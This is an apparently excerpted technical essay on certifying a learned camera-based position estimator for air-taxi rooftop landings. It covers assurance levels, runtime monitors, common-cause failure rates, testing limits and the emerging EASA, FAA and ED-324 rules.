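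- A function on its own takes the full requirement, DAL A.
- A function whose monitor can mark its output as invalid may have DAL C if the monitor has DAL A. This assumes that losing the output matters less than using a wrong one.
- If a function has a sufficiently independent backup, one of the two needs DAL A and the other DAL C. Conventional designs give the higher level to the main function, but with a neural network the backup would take it.

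The rooftop descent combines a monitor with a backup. The monitor, the switch, the camera-free filter and the climb away from the roof would all need DAL A, as would the kernel that separates the partitions. The learned estimator would need DAL C.

The monitor, switch and fallback form a wrapper around the network. A DAL A wrapper must detect all of the network's failures and keep them from disabling the monitor, and the network itself must still meet at least DAL C. Fenn and colleagues add that a developer can take credit for this reduction in the network's assurance level only once in the design.

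The rule about credit stops developers from stacking reductions. Suppose a manufacturer lowers the whole landing guidance system from DAL A to DAL C by arguing that the lidar safety layer would catch any wrong landing path. It can't then use the monitor inside that system to justify lowering the network from C to E.

Even DAL C is hard to demonstrate for a network, because there is no agreed way to show that a network meets a given level and no broadly accepted way to determine its failure rate. In an earlier report, EASA and Daedalean claimed to have determined such rates, but Fenn and colleagues point out that the explanation of the method was withheld from the public.

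Detecting every failure is harder still. A network can fail on an image that resembles its training data, and developers can't specify a monitor for failures they haven't anticipated. The basis for the monitor's limits is also doubtful, because developers set the limits of a DAL A monitor using weaknesses they found while training and testing the network, under a DAL C process at best.

Partitioning can protect the monitor from the network's failures, but it doesn't rule out a common cause that affects both. If glare leads the network to produce a wrong position and also hides the error from the monitor, the monitor accepts the position while running as designed.

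### What a shared cause does to the numbers

A simple formula gives the rate of undetected hazardous errors:

rate = F × (β + (1 − β) × m)

F is the number of hazardous errors per flight hour, and β is the fraction of them whose cause also defeats the monitor. The monitor misses a fraction m of the remaining errors.

Suppose the estimator makes one hazardous error in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 10,000. If the two are independent, an undetected error occurs once in 10 million hours. If 1 per cent of the errors also defeat the monitor, the rate is about a hundred times higher:

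| Errors per hour (F) | Missed independently (m) | Shared causes (β) | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00005% | 10⁻⁹ |

If causes shared with the estimator make the monitor miss 1 per cent of hazardous errors, making the monitor a hundred times better at catching the rest barely reduces the risk. To reach 10⁻⁹ per flight hour with this estimator, the monitor could miss only one hazardous error in a million from all causes. If each flight lasts 15 minutes, the target allows one missed error in four billion descents.

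If the lidar safety layer caught all but one in 1,000 of the errors that pass the monitor, the rate would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. But fog degrades both the camera and the lidar, so their failures are not fully independent. If 1 per cent of the errors that pass the monitor occurred in fog too thick for the lidar, the rate would be about 10⁻⁷.

Some shared causes are easy to overlook, such as the wrong marking size in the database and the misaligned camera described earlier. If a slipped camera mount alone could cause an accident, the design would break EASA's rule against catastrophic single failures, no matter how rarely mounts slip.

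Dario and colleagues measured how many of a runway-locating network's errors a set of simple monitors catches. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20 per cent of the images by a strict standard for locating the runway. The design-domain rules, the detector based on image properties and the detector based on the network's internal values each missed between 77 and 80 per cent of those errors, and all three together missed 52 per cent.

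If the three had been fully independent, they would have missed about 49 per cent together. On ordinary images, shared causes therefore mattered little, and the low detection rate came from the weakness of each monitor. The results were different for images that the researchers had degraded:

| Images | Network wrong | Errors missed by internal-value detector | Errors missed by image-property detector | Images rejected by image-property detector |
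|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not degraded | 20% | 80% | 80% | 19% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 73% | 4% | 95% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 84% | 85% | 19% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 94% | 0% | 100% |

Noise made the network fail and also made the detector that uses the network's internal values less effective, so the two problems had a common cause. The image-property detector caught every error in heavy noise, but only because it rejected every image. Both detectors usually missed the blur.

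These figures don't translate into an accident rate. They count errors in single images, and most of those errors would not endanger an aircraft. The monitors were also deliberately simple. Still, missing half of the errors is far from missing one in 10,000.

### Why testing cannot close the gap

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model software failures as random events, because the inputs arrive unpredictably even though the software itself doesn't wear out. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of a test of T hours without a failure is

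e^(−λT)

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free test so long that software with rate λ would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing it. This gives

T = −ln 0.05 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this gives the three billion hours mentioned earlier. A single failure makes the test longer, and retraining the network means starting the test over, because the new weights amount to a new program.

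Running many copies at once shortens testing, but it can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Developers might instead try to predict a program's reliability from how much it improves as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six recorded stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after developers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

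Accelerated testing works for systems that receive few inputs. A system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need little more than a year. A camera estimator already processes about ten images a second in flight, so its testing cannot be accelerated in the same way. Simulators can run many copies of the estimator cheaply, but the results apply to real flights only if the simulated scenes occur in the same proportions as real ones, including rare scenes that nobody thought to simulate.

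A small test fleet could support a more modest claim, a hazardous error rate of 10⁻³ per hour for the estimator, by flying about 3,000 hours without such an error.

The monitor is harder to test because each test requires a hazardous error for it to catch. To show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 30,000 in a row. If one error occurs naturally every 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours. Engineers therefore have to create the errors themselves, so the result covers only the kinds of error they thought of.

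### A second channel that may be perfect

Combining two imperfect programs seems to offer a way out. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, both should fail together once in a million. But experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For two fallible channels, A and B, the probability that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ is the probability that a channel fails on a particular input. The covariance measures how far the two channels find the same inputs difficult, and engineers can rarely estimate it.

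*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to avoid this term if one channel is very simple. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning it may never fail in a critical way, however long it operates.

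Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when needed, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The reasoning is as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
3. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
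4. Imperfection is a permanent property of the simple channel, so it gives no information about whether the complex channel fails on this occasion.

The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B. The bound has no covariance term because p_B isn't a failure rate that varies from one input to another.

This holds for known values of p_A and p_B, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked. If the complex channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, assessors may also start to doubt the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both:

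P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per use. Better channels could at most halve it, because C contributes the other half.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continued this line of work. Littlewood and Rushby report a result by Povyakalo and Littlewood that does not require the beliefs to be independent. Assessors multiply the claimed probabilities and add their doubts about each claim. If they are 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 per cent confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸, which is a much weaker statement than a failure probability of 10⁻⁸.

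For an aircraft function with a monitor, the formula becomes a rate:

undetected failures per hour ≤ M + F_A × P_B

F_A is the failure rate of the monitored function, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything the function and monitor share, such as a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby see the result as a mathematical basis for pairing a DAL C function with a DAL A monitor.

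Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, formally verified channel. With hazardous estimator errors at 10⁻³ per hour, the best of these values gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if M is zero. They hope that the good record of DAL A software will eventually justify much lower values. Until it does, the formula gives 10⁻⁹ only if the network's error rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Testing for that rate would take 300,000 hours without a hazardous error. A large fleet could fly those hours in a few months, but a manufacturer could hardly complete them before certification.

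### Can a monitor of perception be perfect?

A monitor can be free of software faults and still check the wrong thing. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor on the aircraft checked whether the data on an electronic bus were physically plausible, and treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the bus had failed. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the main displays temporarily went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

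The interface contract for the rooftop descent has a similar weakness, because it requires the monitor to reject positions that change faster than the aircraft is supposed to move. If a gust pushes the aircraft sideways at 5 metres per second, above the assumed maximum of 3, the monitor may reject a correct position when the pilot needs it most.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for how well a monitored property matches the real event. The match varies from one situation to another, so it has a reliability, like the complex channel. For a monitor of perception, the formula therefore needs the earlier miss rate as well:

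undetected failures per hour ≤ M + F_A × (P_B + m)

where m is now the fraction of all hazardous errors that a faultless monitor would accept. If P_B is 10⁻⁴ but one hazardous error in 100 leaves every residual at zero, the rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Proving the monitor's code correct would reduce only the smaller of the two terms in the bracket.

The argument works much better for other parts of the wrapper. If a trusted partition sets the time stamp, an out-of-date stamp is almost the same thing as an out-of-date position, so a verified check on the stamp can be nearly perfect. A kernel that blocks forbidden memory access can be nearly perfect too. Both deal with crashes and delays, but neither can establish whether the position is right.

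Choosing a better property to monitor can help. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring the distribution of fuel among the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably caused few false alarms. In general, they advise taking the property from the safety case, because a component can meet its own requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

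The property that matters for the rooftop descent is the clearance between the aircraft and anything it could hit. A lidar measures this more directly than a residual test does. The lidar's guarantee excludes fog, thin wires and some glass, and clearance alone doesn't show whether the aircraft is above the correct pad. But engineers can state these gaps in advance, and the gaps don't depend on what the network learned.

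A similar formula applies to false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby warn that if a false alarm has serious consequences, the monitor also needs a very strong claim of perfection against false alarms, with a probability of imperfection of perhaps 10⁻⁶. Testing the monitor for false alarms can relax that figure. A false alarm above the roof forces a diversion and uses most of the spare energy, so it can't be treated as harmless.

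### Trusting the wrapper or assuring the network

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two views on where the main effort should go. The dependability view treats the network as untrusted and relies on guards around it, while the trustworthiness view seeks assurance of the network itself.

The best argument for relying on the wrapper is that assuring a critical component requires thoroughly understanding how it behaves, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that a system needs an accurate model of its surroundings to act safely. On the dependability view, no one can assure the accuracy of a model built by learned perception. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that the growing focus on "safe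 AI" over the "safe use of AI" is the opposite of what is required.

With the wrapper, a manufacturer could also retrain the network for a new city without repeating the proofs of the kernel, the switch and the fallback. In a study that NASA and the FAA jointly funded, Peterson and colleagues examined runtime assurance as an alternative to developing a complex function entirely by the conventional process.

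Supporters of assuring the network can reply that its quality matters with any wrapper. The formulas above multiply the network's error rate by the chance that the monitor misses an error. If the network cannot be trusted at all, the safe assumption is that it makes a hazardous error on every descent, so the wrapper alone has to meet the whole target. The conditions for a DAL A wrapper also require the network to meet at least DAL C.

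The reply is even stronger on availability. Dario and colleagues' three monitors together rejected 39 per cent of the images that the network had got right. In heavy fog, the image-property detector rejected 95 per cent of all images, although the network was right on 71 per cent. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use. It is harsh to count some of these rejections as false alarms, because the monitor was supposed to reject images outside the design domain. But an air taxi that has to divert whenever the image becomes hazy would be of little use, and each diversion carries some risk.

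Cima and colleagues therefore want evidence about the network from its data, training and implementation, with runtime monitoring as a complement. This approach can reduce the error rate and the number of rejections, but it can't show that a network will be right on a roof unlike any in its data. Balduzzi and colleagues encountered this problem on an unfamiliar runway.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some systems need both approaches. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other road users, which usually requires learned perception, so the guard itself contains a component that nobody can fully assure. Checking a position above a known pad is a narrower task.

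The safety case for this descent should therefore rely on the wrapper to catch wrong positions. The network still needs enough assurance to support two limited claims, that it makes hazardous errors no more than about once in 1,000 hours and that the monitor seldom has to reject its output. Testing can support both claims for a stated set of pads and weather conditions.

The remaining gap to 10⁻⁹ is too large for checks on the camera image to close, but a second precise source of position could close it. Suppose radio beacons at the pad give a hazardous error once in 10,000 hours and each error lasts a minute, so the beacons are wrong about 1.7 millionths of the time. If the estimator makes one brief hazardous error in 1,000 hours and the causes are independent, both are wrong at once about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. To go undetected, the two errors would also have to agree closely enough to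 pass a comparison, which would bring the rate below the target.

If the beacons are accurate enough to check the network, the assurance argument must explain why the network is needed. Fenn and colleagues raise a similar question about designs whose conventional backup could do the whole job. The beacons are not safe enough alone, because they would give a hazardous error once in 10,000 hours, and one failure could put the aircraft into the edge of the roof. The network is useful because it fails for different reasons than the beacons. That benefit disappears if both use the same wrong survey of the pad, so the comparison needs separately checked data as well as separate sensors.

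## What aviation rules and standards ask of a learned component

In the argument for the rooftop descent, the monitor and the fallback are DAL A, and the learned estimator is DAL C. Developers can follow long-established aviation standards for the monitor and the fallback. For the estimator, Europe has so far published only proposals, and the United States decides case by case. Neither has a final rule on how much a monitor or a partition can relax the requirements for a neural network.

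### Where the existing standards fall short

DO-178C covers avionics software, DO-254 covers electronic hardware, and DO-297 covers integrated modular avionics. DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements to code and show that their tests reach all of the code. At DAL C, the tests must run every statement. At DAL B, they must also produce every outcome of each decision. At DAL A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that no test reaches points to a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for.

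This check is nearly worthless for a neural network, whose program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. It may contain a single kind of decision, which replaces negative values with zero. Processing one image of a landing pad runs every statement and almost certainly produces both outcomes of that decision. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage. A developer could therefore meet the target without testing the network in rain.

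Developers can trace a learned component only in part. They can write a requirement to multiply certain inputs by certain weights, and trace that requirement to the code. This helps show that the aircraft runs the network as trained, but the weights themselves remain untraceable. A joint group of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International described such gaps in SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021).

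Graphics processors pose a different difficulty under DO-254, because buyers seldom have access to the design details. Cima and colleagues also examined whether these processors could comply with EASA's hardware and multicore guidance, and devoted an appendix to the problems they found.

DO-297 is the easiest of these standards to apply to a learned component. It divides responsibility among the supplier of the shared computer, the suppliers of the programs on it and the company that integrates them. The evidence for a partition concerns memory, processor time and devices, so it hardly matters whether the program inside is a neural network. An applicant can therefore rely largely on existing rules to argue that the estimator is isolated, but needs something beyond them to show that its positions are accurate.

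### Learning assurance

EASA asks for learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to functions learned from data. Developers must show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs as required, generalises to new inputs and is robust. EASA set out objectives for learning assurance in Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024, and described them as usable but not definitive guidance. The paper's worked examples include Daedalean's visual landing system.

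The work starts with the operational design domain, which EASA distinguishes from the operational domain of the whole system. The system's domain can be wider. The air taxi might fly at night, while the estimator's domain ends at dusk. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper, reports that the agency calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer can't trace a position to a rule in the network, but can check whether the network produced it under conditions the developers had declared.

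The domain also determines which data the developers need. Suppose they describe it with six properties, such as height, sun angle and rain, and divide each into five ranges. With 100 images for each of the 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, they need about 1.6 million images. At the 20 seconds per image that Daedalean needed for runways, labelling them would take about 8,700 hours. The images would still lack the railing's shadow unless somebody had included shadows among the properties. Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets objectives for such domains but gives no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them.

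EASA's objectives also cover data quality, including whether the labels are correct. The developers keep separate sets of images for training, validation and testing, and record how they produced each version of the network. They don't have to qualify the training software unless they want credit for it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the finished network, which no longer changes.

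Developers verify the network by choosing performance measures and applying them to independent images. They must also set a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform in operation than in testing. A good average isn't enough. If 1 test image in 1,000 shows low sun and the network fails on all of those, it can still be right 99.9 per cent of the time, yet it could fail on every descent on a clear winter afternoon. The developers need either a separate requirement for low sun or a rule that excludes it from the network's operating conditions.

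The network on the aircraft may also differ from the one the developers trained. To save memory and time, an onboard chip may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. EASA wants developers to document such conversions and show that they do not degrade the network's behaviour, which developers can do by running both versions on the same images. If the converted network places all four corners of the pad 2 pixels further left, the calculated position moves 4 centimetres at a height of 20 metres. If the chip changes later, developers must reassess which evidence still holds.

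EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them. Engineers and investigators need technical detail and recorded data, while pilots need information they can act on, such as the outline that Daedalean's system drew over the camera image.

### Monitors as an addition to learning assurance

Safety risk mitigation, a separate part of EASA's framework, deals with the risk that remains when developers can't explain or verify the network well enough. It can include monitoring and architectural measures. The rooftop monitor and its fallback fit this description. These measures supplement learning assurance but do not replace it.

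Two limits in EASA's guidance matter more for the design. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will initially accept only applications whose learned part contains no items at DAL A or B, and only networks trained offline from labelled examples. It also does not let a network's level be lowered simply because the network is one component of a larger system.

The second limit can be read in two ways. Under the first, an applicant could use the conventional method to assign DAL C to an estimator behind a DAL A monitor, and then meet every objective for DAL C. Under the second, the estimator must take the level of the function it supports. That level is A for landing guidance, so EASA would not accept the application. The rooftop design depends on the first reading, which better fits the reference to an assigned level. An applicant should get EASA's written agreement to that reading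 before building much.

EASA can give such agreement for individual projects. Its special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2022) added requirements because the agency's code for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability and ethics. EASA has said it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. An air taxi with a learned estimator would probably need a special condition too.

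### The European proposal

EASA's first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, are dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains an explanatory note and a set of detailed specifications with accepted ways of meeting them. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, which applies to aviation through EASA's own rules. The specifications are general, and a second proposal will connect them to individual areas of aviation. EASA lists rules on VTOL aircraft and air taxis among those the work affects.

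Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA's proposal covers assurance, ethics and human factors for AI that assists or cooperates with people. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. Developers may retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

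EASA's account in the article includes safety risk mitigation, but it doesn't mention lowering the assurance level when a system has a partition, a runtime monitor or a fallback. It does describe continuous monitoring in service, which differs from runtime monitoring. With in-service monitoring, an operator might notice over three months that the estimator's positions have become less accurate at one pad, and close the pad to camera-guided landings. The rooftop monitor works at runtime and has to reject a wrong position within a fraction of a second. A manufacturer needs both kinds of monitoring, with separate evidence for each.

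EASA comes closer to giving credit for independent checks in its guidance on tools, such as software that an approved organisation uses on the ground. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. The same reasoning would favour a monitored estimator, but EASA doesn't extend it to functions on the aircraft. The rooftop monitor probably wouldn't meet the condition either, because it can't fully verify a position when all four corners have shifted together.

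EASA accepted comments on the proposal until 10 March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that the agency had not yet responded. The proposal appears not to have become final by December 2026, so an applicant can use it to see where the rules are heading but can't yet certify an aircraft against it.

### When nobody is on board to take over

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have relative to people. Level 0 systems collect or analyse information without dealing directly with a user or influencing a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems act automatically under a person's oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human involvement.

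The rooftop estimator is hard to classify under this scheme. It only supplies a position and sends nothing to the pilot, which suggests Level 0, but flight control acts on that position automatically. The landing system as a whole would probably be Level 2 with a pilot on board and Level 3 without one. A manufacturer that later removed the pilot would then have to meet different requirements, even if the network stayed the same.

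EASA (2026) first explores Level 3, in which the person responsible may be remote or absent, in Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two subdivisions. In Level 3A, a person oversees the system remotely and steps in when it raises an alert. In Level 3B, no one oversees the system or steps in. The paper also proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person.

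At the end of the rooftop descent, even a pilot on board would react too late. A remote pilot would be slower still, because a half-second delay on the radio link would let the aircraft drift another 0.8 metres at the speed cap. A remote pilot could still choose where to divert, but an onboard system must reject the position and start the climb.

The monitor and switch could form part of an independent oversight system, but they wouldn't be enough alone. A pilot also notices a person walking onto the pad, remembers that the battery allows only one diversion, and may accept damage to the landing gear to avoid something worse. Developers would have to specify such decisions, which are much harder to state than a limit on a residual.

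The blog post also describes an idea under which EASA may reduce an AI system's assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it seems unlikely to help landing guidance that can steer an air taxi into the edge of a roof.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez said in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. If that timetable holds, a pilotless air taxi with a learned landing function is a long way off in Europe.

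Comments on Proposed Issue 3 closed on 12 August 2026. EASA still lists the paper as a proposed issue, and even a final version would be guidance rather than law.

### A joint standard for the learned part

Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that manufacturers need a single process that both the FAA and EASA accept, just as both accept DO-178C. A joint group of EUROCAE and SAE International is writing one for machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

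Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. Developers assure it as a single unit. For the rooftop descent, that unit corresponds to the learned estimator. The monitor, switch and fallback stay outside it, under the standards that already apply to them:

| Part of the rooftop system | Main standard | What it covers |
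|---|---|---|
| Landing function as a whole | ARP4754 and its safety companion, ARP4761 | Failure conditions, architecture and the DAL of each part |
| Data and trained network | ED-324 / ARP6983, once published | Requirements, data, training and verification |
| Code that runs the network | DO-178C | Whether the program correctly calculates the network |
| Monitor, switch, filter and flight control | DO-178C | Conventional software development |
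| Processors and other electronics | DO-254 | Hardware development |
| Partitioned computer | DO-297 | Shared resources and integration |

This arrangement suits runtime assurance because developers decide on the architecture before the new standard, ED-324, applies. ED-324 therefore doesn't need its own rules for a fallback, but authorities also can't use it to determine how much credit to give a monitor.

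*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first issue covers only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, at DAL C or below. According to the presentation, developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment to determine how each function can fail and how serious each failure would be. They can't use the standard if the assessment results in a level above DAL C.

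The last condition is hard to apply to the rooftop descent, because the landing function needs DAL A even if the architecture assigns the estimator DAL C. The presentation gives the limit as an item level, which applies to an individual piece of software or hardware and not to the whole function, so the standard probably covers the estimator. But if an authority rejects the credit for the monitor, the estimator's level rises to A and the standard no longer covers it.

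The draft treats graphics processors, sensors and data links as hardware with random failures. Memory interference occurs whenever the accelerator's workload triggers it, so it is not a random failure. A shared chip would therefore still have to satisfy the multicore guidance.

EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new publication target of 31 December 2026. The drafting group had aimed for June 2026 after an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, but that date has passed. The worked examples and supporting information are due only in June 2027, so an applicant in early 2027 may have the standard but little published material that shows how to apply it.

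### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) builds on existing rules and starts with actual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast this with EASA, which prefers to write general guidance first. The FAA wants to begin with narrow, low-criticality functions and expand as it gains experience. Like EASA, it distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning, and it will begin with fixed ones.

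A developer proposes how to show compliance, and the FAA records the agreed method in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace followed this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted the network's design and operational design domain, a description of the data and training, and test results. The FAA approved the method at DAL D.

This is useful evidence that a neural network can get through the existing approval system. It is weak evidence about landing, because a pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation and lose only some fuel or time. The FAA also did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was one component of a larger program, and EASA's guidance is similar.

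The agencies differ more on what evidence they want. The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses on the development process at the expense of the finished network. The agency expects applicants to write requirements for the network's precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity and coverage of the input range, then show that the installed system meets them. For the rooftop estimator, a sensitivity requirement might be that a 5 per cent change in brightness moves the estimated position by no more than 5 centimetres. Engineers can test this directly, however the network was developed.

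EASA is more explicit about architecture than the FAA. Its framework provides for monitors and fallbacks, but for now it excludes learned items at DAL A and B. The FAA leaves more to negotiation. An American applicant could cite ASTM F3269 and propose a DAL A monitor around a DAL C estimator in an issue paper. That flexibility helps the first applicant, but the next one can't be sure of getting the same terms.

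Research in the United States has moved further than policy. Paul and colleagues based their argument for a DAL A runway system on Overarching Properties, an alternative to following a fixed list of development steps. Under this approach, an applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. A monitor could support the third claim by preventing unintended outputs from reaching flight control. But the applicant would still have to show that the monitor detects them, which is the weak point of the rooftop argument.

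*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on verification methods, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned functions with confidence. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that their safety assurance cannot rely on traditional design assurance. The roadmap's preference for existing rules therefore does not mean the existing evidence is enough.

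### An application for the rooftop descent

A manufacturer that applied to both agencies in December 2026 would have to cover roughly the following:

| Subject | What the applicant would have to show | What no final rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | The severity of each failure, and the independence of monitor and estimator | Whether a DAL A monitor justifies DAL C for the network |
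| Data | Correct labels and coverage of every declared condition | How many images are enough, and how to look for conditions that nobody listed |
| Trained network | Accuracy in each condition, and the same behaviour on the aircraft's chip | Which methods adequately limit errors on new images |
| Isolation | Protection of memory, time, devices and data links | How to bound interference from a shared accelerator |
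| Monitor | Verified checks, a time budget and tests with injected errors | What share of the network's errors it must detect |
| Fallback | Enough energy, a clear path and a safe place to land | What may replace the pilot's judgement on an aircraft without one |
| Later changes | An analysis of each new chip, pad or version of the network | How much testing to repeat for a new city |

The design is possible only if the agencies accept DAL C for the estimator (first row). If they reject it, better data and more testing won't help much, since Europe currently accepts no learned items above that level. The manufacturer would then have to rely on conventional equipment at the pad for the precise landing, and could use the camera only for advice or a less critical check.

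Differences between the agencies could also mean doing some of the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend designing the learned part as a module that can satisfy whichever agency is stricter on each point. They also want the agencies to accept each other's findings under an existing US-EU agreement. For the air taxi, this would mean one estimator with a fixed interface, developed to the European objectives and tested against the FAA's list of characteristics.

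A cautious applicant could begin by carrying the estimator on ordinary flights with its output disconnected from flight control. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's newest concept paper allows such "shadow operations" to collect service experience. Two air taxis that each fly 2,000 hours a year would need nine months to record the 3,000 error-free hours that the assurance argument requires of the estimator. The recordings would also show how often the monitor would have forced a diversion. The recordings count only if the aircraft descend to rooftop pads in the declared conditions, so the manufacturer first needs another approved way to land there.
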